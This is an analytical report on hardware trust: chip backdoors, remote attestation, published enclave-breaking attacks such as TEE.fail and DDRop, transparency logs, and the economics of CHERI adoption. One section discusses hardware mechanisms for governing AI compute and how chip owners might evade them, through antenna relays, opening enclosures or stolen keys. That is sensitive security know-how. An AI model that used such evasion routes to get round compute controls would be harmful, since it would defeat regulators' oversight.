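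Ordinary testing is poor at finding hidden circuits, because it checks that a chip does what it should, but not whether it does anything else. Suppose a circuit stays inactive until a particular 64-bit number arrives. At a billion tries per second, testing every number would take about 585 years. Testers can instead compare the chip's power use and timing with those of a good chip, but a small circuit's effect can be lost in the normal variation between chips. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a hidden circuit around a single capacitor. The capacitor collects a little charge each time a chosen wire switches, and a program that switches the wire rapidly enough gains full privileges.

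### What inspection can find

An open design, such as that of the OpenTitan security chip, lets outsiders look for backdoors in the engineers' description and check claims about it, including leakage contracts. The published design doesn't show anything the design tools or the factory added afterwards.

In imaging, a laboratory removes a finished chip's layers one by one, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the layout. This can reveal circuits that the factory added and counterfeits with a different design. It can miss changes to the chemical treatment that leave the wiring unchanged. It also can't expose a tampered design tool if that tool produced the layout used for the comparison. Imaging destroys the chip, so customers can only use chips that haven't been examined this way.

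Randomised placement can make a factory's backdoor miss its target, though it doesn't detect anything. The buyer loads a processor design onto an FPGA, or reconfigurable chip, in a randomly chosen arrangement, so the factory can't know in advance which part of the silicon will hold, say, the bit that grants full privileges. This doesn't protect against a backdoor in the processor design, in the software that arranges it, or in the FPGA's fixed parts, such as its external connections.

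### The price of a credible chip

How much more it costs to make hardware that outsiders can verify, compared with hardware that is merely correct, depends on the attack. Some advocates of capability systems claim that it costs vastly more, so no manufacturer can sell it at a competitive price, but they give no figures.

If a factory alters the layout, every chip it makes has the same change, so taking apart one chip may be enough to find it. Even if that cost $1 million, it would add only 10 cents per chip when spread over ten million chips. But if an attacker replaces only one chip in 10,000, taking apart 100 randomly chosen chips would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a replacement. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require destroying about 30,000 chips.

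A buyer could also run each calculation on three chips from unrelated manufacturers and compare the answers. This roughly triples the cost and would expose a chip that gives wrong answers, but it would not detect one that calculates correctly while leaking the key.

Randomised placement addresses leaks that depend on tapping a known circuit, but the resulting processor runs slowly. Wistoff and colleagues ran OpenC910 at 50 MHz on an FPGA, whereas they targeted 2 GHz, 40 times as fast, in their design software for an ordinary chip. They weren't trying to make the FPGA version fast, so the real slowdown may be smaller. A fortyfold slowdown would rule out this approach for a data centre. A device that only stores keys and signs a few messages a minute would be fast enough at 50 MHz, and its owner could keep using cheap, unverified chips for work that doesn't involve the keys.

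## What remote attestation can and cannot prove

A hospital that rents a server in someone else's data centre never sees the machine, so it can't have a laboratory take one of the chips apart, as an owner could. Remote attestation lets the hospital check which software the server has loaded before sending it any patient records.

### From measurement to signature

Suppose the hospital wants the rented server to run a program that summarises records. The check works roughly like this:

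1. When the program loads, the processor computes a *measurement* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes.
2. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The hospital sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the program's public key, the random number and its own firmware version into a report. It signs the report with an attestation key that should never leave the chip.
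5. The server sends the hospital the report, along with certificates that link the attestation key to the chip's manufacturer.
6. The hospital checks the signature, the certificates and the random number, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
7. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the records with the program's public key and sends them.

The random number guards against replay attacks, in which someone presents an old report that no longer describes the machine (IETF, *RATS Security Considerations*, 2026). The hospital can get the expected measurement from the program's author, or derive it by compiling the source code itself if the author supports reproducible builds.

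Attestation doesn't show that the program is sound. If the program contains a buffer overflow, the processor measures the faulty code and signs the result, and the hospital sees the value it expected. An attacker who later exploits the overflow doesn't change the measurement, because the processor took it when the program loaded. In *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, Ryan Hurst recommends a fresh report for each important operation, and the certificate service he is building requests one for every certificate it signs. That ties each certificate to a particular enclave, but a hijacked program still passes if the report only covers the software as it was loaded. Evidence of soundness has to come from something else, such as a proof like seL4's. Attestation can then show that the server loaded the kernel the proof covers.

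The hospital also has to trust several parties:

| Party | How it could let the hospital down |
|---|---|
| The chip's manufacturer | It designs a faulty chip, or certifies a key that isn't in a genuine chip |
| The program's author | The program has a bug or a backdoor |
| Whoever supplies the expected measurement | The value belongs to a different program |
| Whoever supplies the checking software | The software accepts a bad report |
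| Anyone who can touch the server | He extracts the attestation key |

The table omits the administrators who run the server's operating system remotely, because the hospital no longer has to trust them with its data if the hardware works. This is the main attraction of the technique.

### Enclaves on processors and AI chips

Attestation would achieve little if the server's operating system could read the records as soon as they arrived. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), should prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) never hold. The industry calls this *confidential computing*.

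Intel's SGX protects a chosen part of a program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into it with few changes. But the trusted computing base then includes the virtual machine's operating system, often Linux. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a platform called SCONE that isolates individual components to keep that base smaller.

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia has extended the same protection to its Hopper and Blackwell chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works alongside Intel's TDX. The Intel processor produces a report on the virtual machine, each GPU produces a report on itself, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass. The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the processor and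 the GPUs. A customer can therefore protect both her prompts and the model's *weights*, the numbers a developer most wants to protect. But Nvidia also supplies the expected values for the GPU's driver and firmware, so the customer relies on one company for the chip, the signing key and the values used to check the GPU's report.

Attestation reports leave some things out. On Nvidia's B300 machines, several customers can share the network that connects the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer could check her GPUs and the reported health of the network, but not the program that manages the network or the tables that direct its traffic. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation also doesn't establish where a machine is. Location matters because it determines who can physically reach the hardware.

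### Attacks with a circuit board

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. A fourth followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
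| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, indirectly Nvidia GPUs |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent |

Each attacker needs physical access to the server and, at least for TEE.fail and DDRop, control of its operating system. A dishonest cloud provider has both. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the WireTap team extracted a key within 45 minutes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that says TEE.fail takes three minutes.

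WireTap and TEE.fail exploit how these servers encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical. If a memory cell holds either "yes" or "no", someone watching the wires sees only two patterns. He can't decrypt them, but once he learns which one means "yes", he can read the cell from then on.

Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to recover an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign a report stating that any unprotected program was running in an enclave. They also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation without attacking a GPU, by passing off a genuine report from another computer as their own and running AI workloads unprotected.

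*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness, which is that the processor can decrypt the data it reads from memory but can't tell whether it is current. The interposer drops selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On TDX, the attack gave a virtual machine with a backdoor the measurement of a legitimate one. The attacker needs one short visit to install the interposer and does the rest through software.

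Intel said the DDR4 attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional integrity mode for extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this mode doesn't stop DDRop from forging an attestation. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

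The manufacturers are entitled to limit their threat model, and Intel did so publicly before anyone built these devices. But many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever holds the server. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation. KU Leuven, where researchers worked on Battering RAM and DDRop, also points to data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as risks. An enclave can still protect the hospital against a hacker who takes over the server from abroad, but it protects against the cloud provider only if the provider guards its racks from its own staff.

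Hurst goes further, arguing that cloud enclaves will never defeat a determined operator. This is true of the servers on sale now, but the history of SGX suggests that the obstacle is partly the loss of performance and memory capacity. Intel's earlier version for PCs encrypted data differently on each write and resisted this kind of attack, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version handles up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that Intel dropped the PC version partly for performance reasons and that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't currently realistic. Intel has also said that it can't change the encryption on existing chips through an update.

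Other attacks need no interposer. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud provider could use altered start-up firmware to read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD servers. The attack worked every time. AMD considered it within its threat model and issued patches. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret from which an older AMD processor derives its attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker could falsely claim to be running patched firmware.

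### A stolen key from somebody else's server

An attacker who steals the attestation key from one server can use it against people who have never used that server. In a *diversion attack*, he redirects a hospital's connection to his own machine, which presents a report signed with the stolen key. The signature is valid and the measurement matches the one the hospital expects, so the hospital sends him its records.

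In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team examined seven ways of tying the attestation report to the encrypted connection, and none prevented a client from checking one machine and sending its data to another. The affected products included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objected that the researchers had broken a protocol, not attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, but its distinction is correct, and engineers can repair a protocol without replacing chips. A better protocol still has to specify which machines are acceptable.

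Some arithmetic shows how much this choice matters. Suppose there are 500,000 servers of a certain type, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone has extracted its key. If the hospital accepts a report from any of them, the chance that at least one usable stolen key exists is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^500,000 ≈ 99.3%.

If it accepts only 200 particular servers, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, or checks that the machine is in a secure data centre. Intel suggests that owners show which machines they control, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it holds. These measures reduce the danger, but they again require trust in the operator, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

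### Private Cloud Compute and public logs

An author could also publish a sound program and secretly give one customer a different version. Apple tried to prevent this in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the user's device. According to Hurst, Apple publishes every production build in a *transparency log*, a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurement matches a logged build. Apple also released a virtual research environment where outsiders can examine its claims.

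Such logs commonly use a tree of fingerprints. The operator computes a fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. Changing any old entry would change that last fingerprint. With this tree, a device needs only 20 other fingerprints to confirm that a build is in a log of 1,048,576 entries. In the general scheme that Hurst recommends, independent witnesses sign the final fingerprint, so the operator can't show different people different logs unless the witnesses collude.

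Suppose a government secretly orders Apple to copy one woman's requests. Apple could write a build that does this, but her phone would refuse to use a server running it until Apple added the build to a public log, where researchers could find it. The log doesn't stop Apple from publishing a bad build, and someone has to inspect the build closely enough to notice the problem. Browsers similarly require websites' security certificates to appear in public logs, so anyone watching can spot one that a company issued wrongly.

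Logs therefore make it riskier for an author to cheat, but they don't protect against the other parties in the table. A thief with a stolen attestation key can claim to run any build in the log. Apple also designs the chips and writes the phone software that checks the log, so its users rely on one company in several roles.

### Rules built into AI chips

Some researchers want to use similar hardware to show governments how companies use AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much computing a training run used, which other chips they were connected to, or where they were. With *offline licensing*, a chip would work only while it had a valid licence. Existing chips may be able to produce simple reports, for instance by running a test of an AI model inside an enclave and signing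 the result. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes attestation of this kind, but it assumes that the GPU is trustworthy and does not cover physical attacks, which is a serious gap if the chip's owner wants to cheat.

The most ambitious proposal is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small *guarantee processor* that checks the chip's work against a set of rules and can block it. The rules could change after the chip was sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these devices conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing at the same time.

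Dalrymple, who co-wrote the proposal, divides its guarantees between the owner and the authority. The owner must be able to trust that the hardware will never leak or alter his data, whatever firmware anyone installs later. The authority must be able to trust that the hardware will refuse forbidden computations, even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner. The owner must also know that only publicly disclosed rules can stop his work. This addresses Ross Anderson's complaint that trusted computing favoured film studios over a PC's owner.

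The guarantee processors have to cooperate to apply a rule about large training runs. A former US order, for example, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 8.6 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so reaching the threshold in that time takes roughly 11,600 chips. Checking each chip separately would wrongly approve its share of the run, so the processors must recognise one another over encrypted connections and add up their totals.

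To prevent spying, Dalrymple wants the rules to work even on machines that can receive data but not send it. Such a machine could work out its location from signed satellite signals. But an owner might put the antenna in a permitted country and relay the signals to a chip elsewhere. The chip would need a reliable clock to detect the added delay.

**Tampering** is the hardest problem, because the owner can work on the chip in private for months. Dalrymple's enclosure would have sensors for heat, force and electrical interference, and would destroy the chip's keys if they detected an intrusion. It would also generate noise to mask leaking signals. He argues that every attack has to cross the enclosure's surface, so engineers should be able to list the routes and block them. That argument supports trying the approach but doesn't show that a particular enclosure works, and he acknowledges that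 some component problems remain unsolved. If a chip costs $30,000, a government could spend $3 million and ruin 100 of them while practising an attack.

However, the owner might have to open many enclosures. Fifty technicians who each opened one a day would need about 232 days to get 11,600 chips past the rules, and inspectors might notice. This protection disappears if a key from one opened chip lets the owner impersonate all the others, as TEE.fail did with Intel's chips. Designers therefore have to make keys hard to steal and also limit what one stolen key can do.

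Another objection is that **authorities could misuse the controls**. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly implemented mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Dalrymple would require a *quorum* to change the rules, for example five of seven governments, and would let the members permanently give up the power to impose certain kinds of rule. This would restrain a single government but not five that agreed with one another. He would also allow some confidential material in the rules, such as the contents of safety tests, which could be used to hide a restriction. If the rules can change every ten minutes, as he suggests for emergencies, anyone who stole enough of the signing keys could shut down AI chips around the world.

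Chip makers could also gain power over their customers. O'Gara and colleagues count this as a benefit because Nvidia, for instance, could stop buyers from using gaming chips for AI training against its terms of service, but buyers may well disagree. The think tank IFP published a proposal for an open design that independent experts could audit, with about $30 million over three years to build a convincing prototype. The proposal's author also worked on the flexHEG reports. Auditing the design would reveal a rule written for the manufacturer's benefit, but not a circuit that the factory added later. Dalrymple expects future versions to put the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip. That would probably make the processor harder to bypass, but a single manufacturer would then make both the AI chip and the processor meant to control it.

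## Why safer designs have sold poorly

In 2019 the British government started a £70 million programme to help bring CHERI to market. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (July 2025) from UKRI, the body that funds British research, found that the technology worked but that no fully commercial product contained it. The report attributes this mainly to the cost of new processors, weak demand and the amount of software that would have to change, and better engineering can't remove all of these obstacles.

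### Security that buyers can't see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden defects can ruin a market. Ross Anderson later applied the argument to computer security. Suppose half the routers on sale are secure. A buyer would pay £120 for a secure router and £80 for an insecure one, but she can't tell them apart, so she offers at most £100 for either. If a secure router costs £110 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and stops making them. Buyers eventually learn that only insecure routers are left, and the price falls to £80. A buyer and a careful maker would both have gained from a sale at £115, but the maker had no way to prove that his router was secure.

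Evidence about real buyers fits this account. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), commissioned by Britain's technology ministry, says consumers haven't demanded more secure technology because they are largely unaware of the risks. UKRI cites a survey in which many consumers worried about cyber security but few would pay extra for it. (The same consultancy, RSM, wrote both reports, so they aren't independent of each other.)

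Buyers' difficulty in judging security only partly explains why safer designs have sold poorly. Even buyers who could judge it perfectly might refuse to pay for it because they expect to lose little in an attack. Large companies can hire experts to judge security for them, and they still rarely ask for safer chips. Research that DSIT cites found that companies tend to prioritize hardware security only when a regulation or compliance rule requires it.

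### Losses that fall on someone else

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. UKRI cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in losses, most of which fell on CrowdStrike's customers. If a vendor could prevent such an accident with $50 million of extra work but would bear only 0.5 per cent of the loss, its share would be $27 million. The work would cost the vendor more than it saved, even if the vendor knew the accident was coming. Software licences often limit what customers can recover, and a company that only designs the processor is even less exposed to the losses.

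UKRI also repeats a doubtful claim that CHERI could have greatly reduced or even prevented the outage. CrowdStrike's code ran inside the Windows kernel and read past the end of a list, which crashed the machine. On CHERI the machine would probably have crashed too, as in the FreeBSD test, unless the code had been in a compartment that could fail by itself or an exception had revealed the mistake before the update went out.

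### Everyone waits for everyone else

Hardware makers won't build a chip that no software uses, and developers won't write that software until the chip exists. According to DSIT, developing the kind of processor used in phones takes 200 to 300 engineer-years, or hundreds of millions of dollars. CHERI's circuits would take up chip space that could go to features customers already ask for, such as better cameras and longer battery life. Apple, Google and Microsoft would have to adapt their operating systems without breaking the apps people already own. The people DSIT interviewed agreed that these companies were unlikely to ask for CHERI in Arm's next processors, and that Arm had no economic reason to act alone.

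Companies can all turn down a project in this way even when it would have made money for each of them. In an invented example, a project needs a chip designer, a compiler team, an operating-system maker and application developers. The chip designer would have to spend $300 million, and would earn $500 million if the other three took part but nothing if any of them stayed out. If it gives each of the others an independent 80 per cent chance of taking part, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Its expected income is then $256 million, which is less than it would spend, so it declines. At 90 per cent each, its expected income rises to about $365 million and it goes ahead.

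A firm order from a big customer would reduce this uncertainty, but favourable opinions don't have the same effect. In a survey for the British programme, 80 per cent of respondents rated the Morello board positively, but only 14 responded, six of them businesses. The programme had hoped for positive evaluations from 200 companies and, according to UKRI, probably missed that target. UKRI concluded that adoption in phones, the route the programme originally planned, was "not likely in the medium term".

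The CHERI Alliance, the technology's trade association, reviewed CHERI's adoption again in early 2026, drawing on public sources and discussions with the people involved (Finney, 2026, *Introducing the CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026*). The alliance's *CHERI Adoption* lists obstacles including limited production silicon, fragmented programming tools and limited commercial demand. Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. A trade association has little reason to exaggerate them.

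Slow adoption is a further risk for small suppliers. Car makers take five to eight years to adopt new technology, partly because each new model competes with the models they already sell. DSIT heard of suppliers that signed agreements to put their inventions into new vehicles but went out of business before the vehicles went on sale. Telecoms companies also keep equipment for years and have thin profit margins. One interviewee said, "we cannot provide security in a business that doesn't make money".

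### Old code on a new processor

UKRI reports that projects moving software to CHERI changed less than 0.1 per cent of the code, yet it calls the work of updating the phone ecosystems prohibitive. Both can be true, because 0.1 per cent of a billion lines is still a million lines, spread across thousands of companies, and developers have to find each one and test the result.

For example, Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa (2026) got CRuby running on an emulated CHERI-RISC-V machine by changing 464 lines in 40 files, about 0.077 per cent of the code. CRuby is the standard program for running Ruby, a programming language used in many web applications.

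One of the changes was in the garbage collector, which frees memory that a Ruby program no longer needs. It searches the stack for pointers to find which objects are still in use. It starts at the address of a variable at the top of the stack and moves along one value at a time. On CHERI, the capability for that variable covers only the variable itself, so reading the next value raises an exception. The researchers fixed this by starting from the processor's stack pointer, whose bounds cover the whole stack. The fix is short, but finding it requires knowing both how CHERI sets bounds and what the garbage collector does.

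The port passed 29,609 of 34,046 tests, or 87 per cent. Of the 4,437 failures, 2,931 came from a single test program that crashed before finishing, and 818 came from a missing library. The researchers hadn't yet explained the other 688. They left out the part of Ruby that translates programs into machine code as they run, and the part that calls code written in other languages. Both are difficult to port, so the 0.077 per cent figure probably understates the work for the whole of CRuby.

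The port also provides less protection than the hardware allows. CRuby keeps many objects on one page of memory, and Liu and colleagues left each pointer with bounds that cover the whole page, so the hardware would not detect an overflow from one Ruby object into another on the same page. Akerlof's problem applies here too, because a customer told that Ruby "runs on CHERI" would have no reason to suspect this gap.

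### What programmers find difficult

Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, watched nine people with experience of C move an 89-line program to CHERI for the first time. The participants only needed to change the types of five variables. Before starting, they had to read two guides, 43 and 33 pages long. The researchers turned away four other people who hadn't read the guides or couldn't answer basic questions about CHERI.

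The compiler produced two warnings. The first was about a line that added an offset to a pointer. Both the offset and the pointer had types that hold capabilities, so the compiler couldn't determine which one's bounds the result should have. All nine participants fixed this, but only one on the first attempt.

The second warning was about a file pointer that the program had stored in a `long`, which can't hold a capability. The program passed this value through several functions, so changing its type only in the first one removed the warning but didn't stop the program from crashing. Six participants fixed the problem and three gave up.

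Five participants were wrongly confident that the warnings wouldn't affect the running program. Several understood the theory but made changes at random, which the researchers call "floundering". One said they were "charging around just hoping to change things".

The nine participants also reviewed four proposed changes to other programs. Three were genuine fixes from CheriBSD, but only three participants accepted one of them, four accepted another and six accepted the third. The fourth change got the size of a pointer wrong, and seven participants correctly rejected it. In this exercise the researchers were more interested in the participants' reasoning than in their verdicts, because the participants couldn't see the full programs.

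Nine people are too few to estimate how often programmers in general would fail. With six successes out of nine, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 30 to 93 per cent. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether CHERI is harder to learn than Rust. But it is evidence against the suggestion that C programmers can simply recompile their code. In a summary of the programme's outcomes, UKRI (2025) says developers can use CHERI without learning a new language or extensively rewriting code. That is literally correct, but these participants still had to learn new rules about a language they already knew.

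This may be one of the easier obstacles to remove, because clearer warnings and shorter guides would have helped with much of what went wrong. Participants also described CHERI more precisely after the session than before. Engineers who know CHERI remain scarce. Finn (2026), in *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*, was still asking the CHERI community for more, and the UK government wants to offer training that leads to a recognised professional title.

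### Certification and delay

Military software often runs for decades, and much of it is written in C or C++. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) calls such software "legacy-by-design" and says this makes rebuilding it for safer hardware attractive. But certification is a major concern, because people can be injured if the software fails. Inspectors who approved a program on one processor will probably want new evidence before approving it on another. The organisations that would gain most from CHERI may therefore also pay the most to adopt it.

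In 2008 microkerneldude argued that evaluation at the highest level was affordable for military systems but not for phones that sell for a few hundred dollars. But the number of units sold matters as much as the price. At $1,000 per line, the rule of thumb for EAL6, evaluating a kernel of 10,000 lines would cost $10 million. Spread over the units sold, that is $10,000 per aircraft for a thousand aircraft, but only $1 per phone for ten million phones. At the same rate, evaluating 20 million lines of other software would cost $20 billion, which no phone maker could recover.

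The delay caused by certification can cost a company more than the evaluation. Suppose a product would earn $100 million a year until a rival overtakes it on a fixed date. If certification takes a year and costs $10 million, the maker loses $100 million in sales on top of the fee. Later changes to the product also need new evidence, as changes to seL4 do, which is hard for a company that sends out security updates every month.

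### The iAPX 432, the VAX security kernel and MPX

People often cite three earlier products as evidence that nobody wants safer designs, but they failed for different reasons.

**Intel's iAPX 432**, released in 1981, controlled access to objects in memory with capabilities that the processor checked. It was much slower than ordinary microprocessors of the time, and many engineers concluded that hardware capabilities were too slow to be practical. In 1988, Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen traced much of the lost speed to causes unrelated to capabilities. The compiler produced poor code, for instance by using a slow kind of function call where a faster one would have worked, and the processor had no cache and no registers for data.

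So the 432 is weak evidence against capabilities, and weaker still because Morello loads a capability as fast as an ordinary number. The 432's failure is also weak evidence about demand for security. Intel sold it mainly as a way to write large programs more easily, and customers had good reasons to reject it whatever they thought of its protection. For example, it couldn't run software written for Intel's 8086 family, which IBM chose for its PC in the same year.

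**Digital's VAX security kernel** is better evidence that demand was missing. Digital spent most of the 1980s building it to earn the Orange Book's A1 rating. It divided one VAX computer into virtual machines that ran Digital's existing operating systems, so customers could keep their software. Its developers reported that it ran well enough for them to do much of their own work on it. Digital nevertheless cancelled it in 1990, before selling it as a product.

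People who worked on Digital's project have mentioned low sales forecasts, American restrictions on exporting such systems and a lack of features that customers expected. The export rules shrank the market regardless of foreign demand. The missing features were partly a result of the long development, because customers were moving from shared minicomputers to networks of workstations while Digital was still gathering its evidence. Too few people would pay for the system by the time it was ready, which only partly supports the usual explanation that nobody would pay for high assurance.

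**Intel's MPX** had fewer coordination problems. Intel built it into ordinary processors from 2015, and Linux and GCC, a widely used compiler, supported it. MPX checked pointers against bounds, as CHERI does, but kept most bounds in separate tables in memory. Looking them up took time, and two threads could leave a pointer and its bounds mismatched. When old code changed a pointer without updating the table, MPX detected the mismatch and let the pointer access any address. This kept old programs running but removed the protection where a program mixed old and new code.

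Oleksenko and colleagues tested MPX in 2018 and measured an average slowdown of about 50 per cent with the better compiler. They also found that MPX offered no protection for freed memory. Software tools that needed no special hardware did a comparable job. GCC and Linux later dropped their support, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues now list MPX as deprecated. Since the chips were already in people's computers, the main problem was poor engineering. We can't tell from MPX whether developers would have used a fast version that worked.

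### When a 3 per cent slowdown pays for itself

Suppose a bank spends $1 billion a year on computing, and a safer processor would slow its programs by 3 per cent. To do the same work, the bank would have to buy about 3 per cent more computing, at a cost of about $30 million a year. Switching to the safer processor makes financial sense only if it reduces the bank's expected annual losses by at least that much.

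Let f be the number of successful attacks per year, D the total harm from each, r the share of that harm the new processor would prevent, and s the share of the harm that falls on the bank. The bank should buy if

s × r × f × D ≥ $30 million.

In the table, each attack does $800 million of harm.

| | Attacks per year (f) | Harm prevented (r) | Bank's share (s) | Bank's saving | Saving minus cost |
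|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank bears all losses | 0.1 | 50% | 100% | $40 million | +$10 million |
| Half falls on customers and others | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | $20 million | −$10 million |
| Attacks become twice as frequent | 0.2 | 50% | 50% | $40 million | +$10 million |
| Attackers also find other ways in | 0.2 | 25% | 50% | $20 million | −$10 million |

In the second row, the purchase would save society $40 million and cost $30 million, but the bank refuses because it would receive only half the benefit, or $20 million. Making the bank pay for its customers' losses would change its decision, even with the same technology. The last row matters because a thief who can no longer use a buffer overflow may turn to a stolen password.

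The table leaves out the cost of switching and the savings on maintenance. If moving the bank's software cost $100 million, spread over ten years, the extra $10 million a year would cancel the gain in the first and third rows. On maintenance, UKRI reports an expected 7 per cent gain in developers' productivity, because they would spend less time on patches. If the bank spent $200 million a year on developers, that gain would be worth $14 million, nearly half the cost of the slowdown. But the forecast comes from the programme that promoted CHERI, and most participants UKRI surveyed said the gain was hard to measure. The only two estimates they gave were 10 and 50 per cent.

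The case is much weaker for smaller companies. In a 2024 British survey that UKRI cites, medium and large businesses that had lost money or data, or suffered some other material harm, reported that a year's attacks cost them £17,970 on average. If safer hardware halved that, it would save about £9,000 a year, which would justify a 3 per cent slowdown only for a company that spent less than £300,000 a year on computing. Averages like this can hide rare disasters, but most managers decide based on what they have seen.

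### Whether the world is hostile enough

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that safer designs sell poorly because attacks don't yet make weak designs fail early. A new company is more likely to fail because nobody wants its product than because someone attacks it, and attackers have bigger targets. So it builds quickly, using conventional methods that new employees already know. By the time it is large enough to attract serious attackers, it can afford to manage its security problems without fixing their cause. The three authors also doubt that a disaster would change this. They expect frightened companies to spend more on the usual methods, because those count as best practice.

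They give cryptocurrency as their example of a sufficiently hostile environment, because a flaw can let a thief take the money at once and nobody can reverse the payment. They expect only very secure systems to survive there. Bitcoin's core software has indeed survived years of attack, despite the enormous sums a successful attacker could steal. But thieves have repeatedly robbed cryptocurrency exchanges and related services, and in 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Investors keep funding new services, so weak designs reappear as fast as attackers destroy them. Attacks therefore seem to make the surviving systems stronger without making secure design normal.

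Others think gradual repair is the sensible choice. Meignan--Masson and colleagues point out that whether developers adopt a protection often depends on the engineering effort it requires, and that rewriting a mature system of millions of lines is often too expensive. The system's owner can instead add memory tagging, or write only the new code in a safer language, as Google increasingly did with Android. A company that improves its software this way gets some benefit every year and doesn't have to commit to a processor that may never sell.

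On the figures above, gradual repair is a reasonable choice for most individual buyers today, even where it is a poor one for society. It is less reasonable if attacks are becoming more frequent, because switching takes so long. If the bank bears half the losses, as in the table's second row, the new processor breaks even at 0.15 successful attacks a year, or about one every seven years. Suppose attacks double every two years and the bank waits until they reach that rate to begin a six-year switch. By the time it finishes, it would face 1.2 attacks a year, and the processor would save it $240 million a year at a cost of $30 million. To avoid most of the losses during the switch, the bank would have to start while the processor would still cost more than it saved.

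## Routes into commercial products

As of December 2026, customers cannot buy a server that uses CHERI. They can get only a microcontroller from one small company and some processor designs that other companies could build into chips. Finney (2026), in *CHERI Adoption Study*, puts the shortage of chips at the top of a list of obstacles and specifically mentions chips that can run Linux.

### What is on sale

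Announcements about CHERI use "available" for anything from a licensable design to a finished chip, so it helps to separate the stages.

| Product | What it is | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Morello (Arm) | Fast research processor | Prototype, made in limited numbers |
| ICENI (SCI Semiconductor) | Microcontroller with CHERI | First chips made, company taking orders |
| CHERI processors (Codasip) | Designs for other chip makers | Available to license |
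| Earl Grey (OpenTitan) | Security chip without CHERI | In mass production |
| Earl Grey 2 (OpenTitan) | Security chip with optional CHERI | Still in design |

ICENI is the closest thing to a commercial CHERI chip, and it arrived late. In April 2025, Semiconductor Digest carried an announcement that it would go on sale that year. In November, the CHERIoT project (2025), which develops the chip's instruction set, said the first chips were on their way back from the factory and mass production would follow in the new year. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) showed a chip running at up to 250 MHz. Its author discloses that he co-founded SCI.

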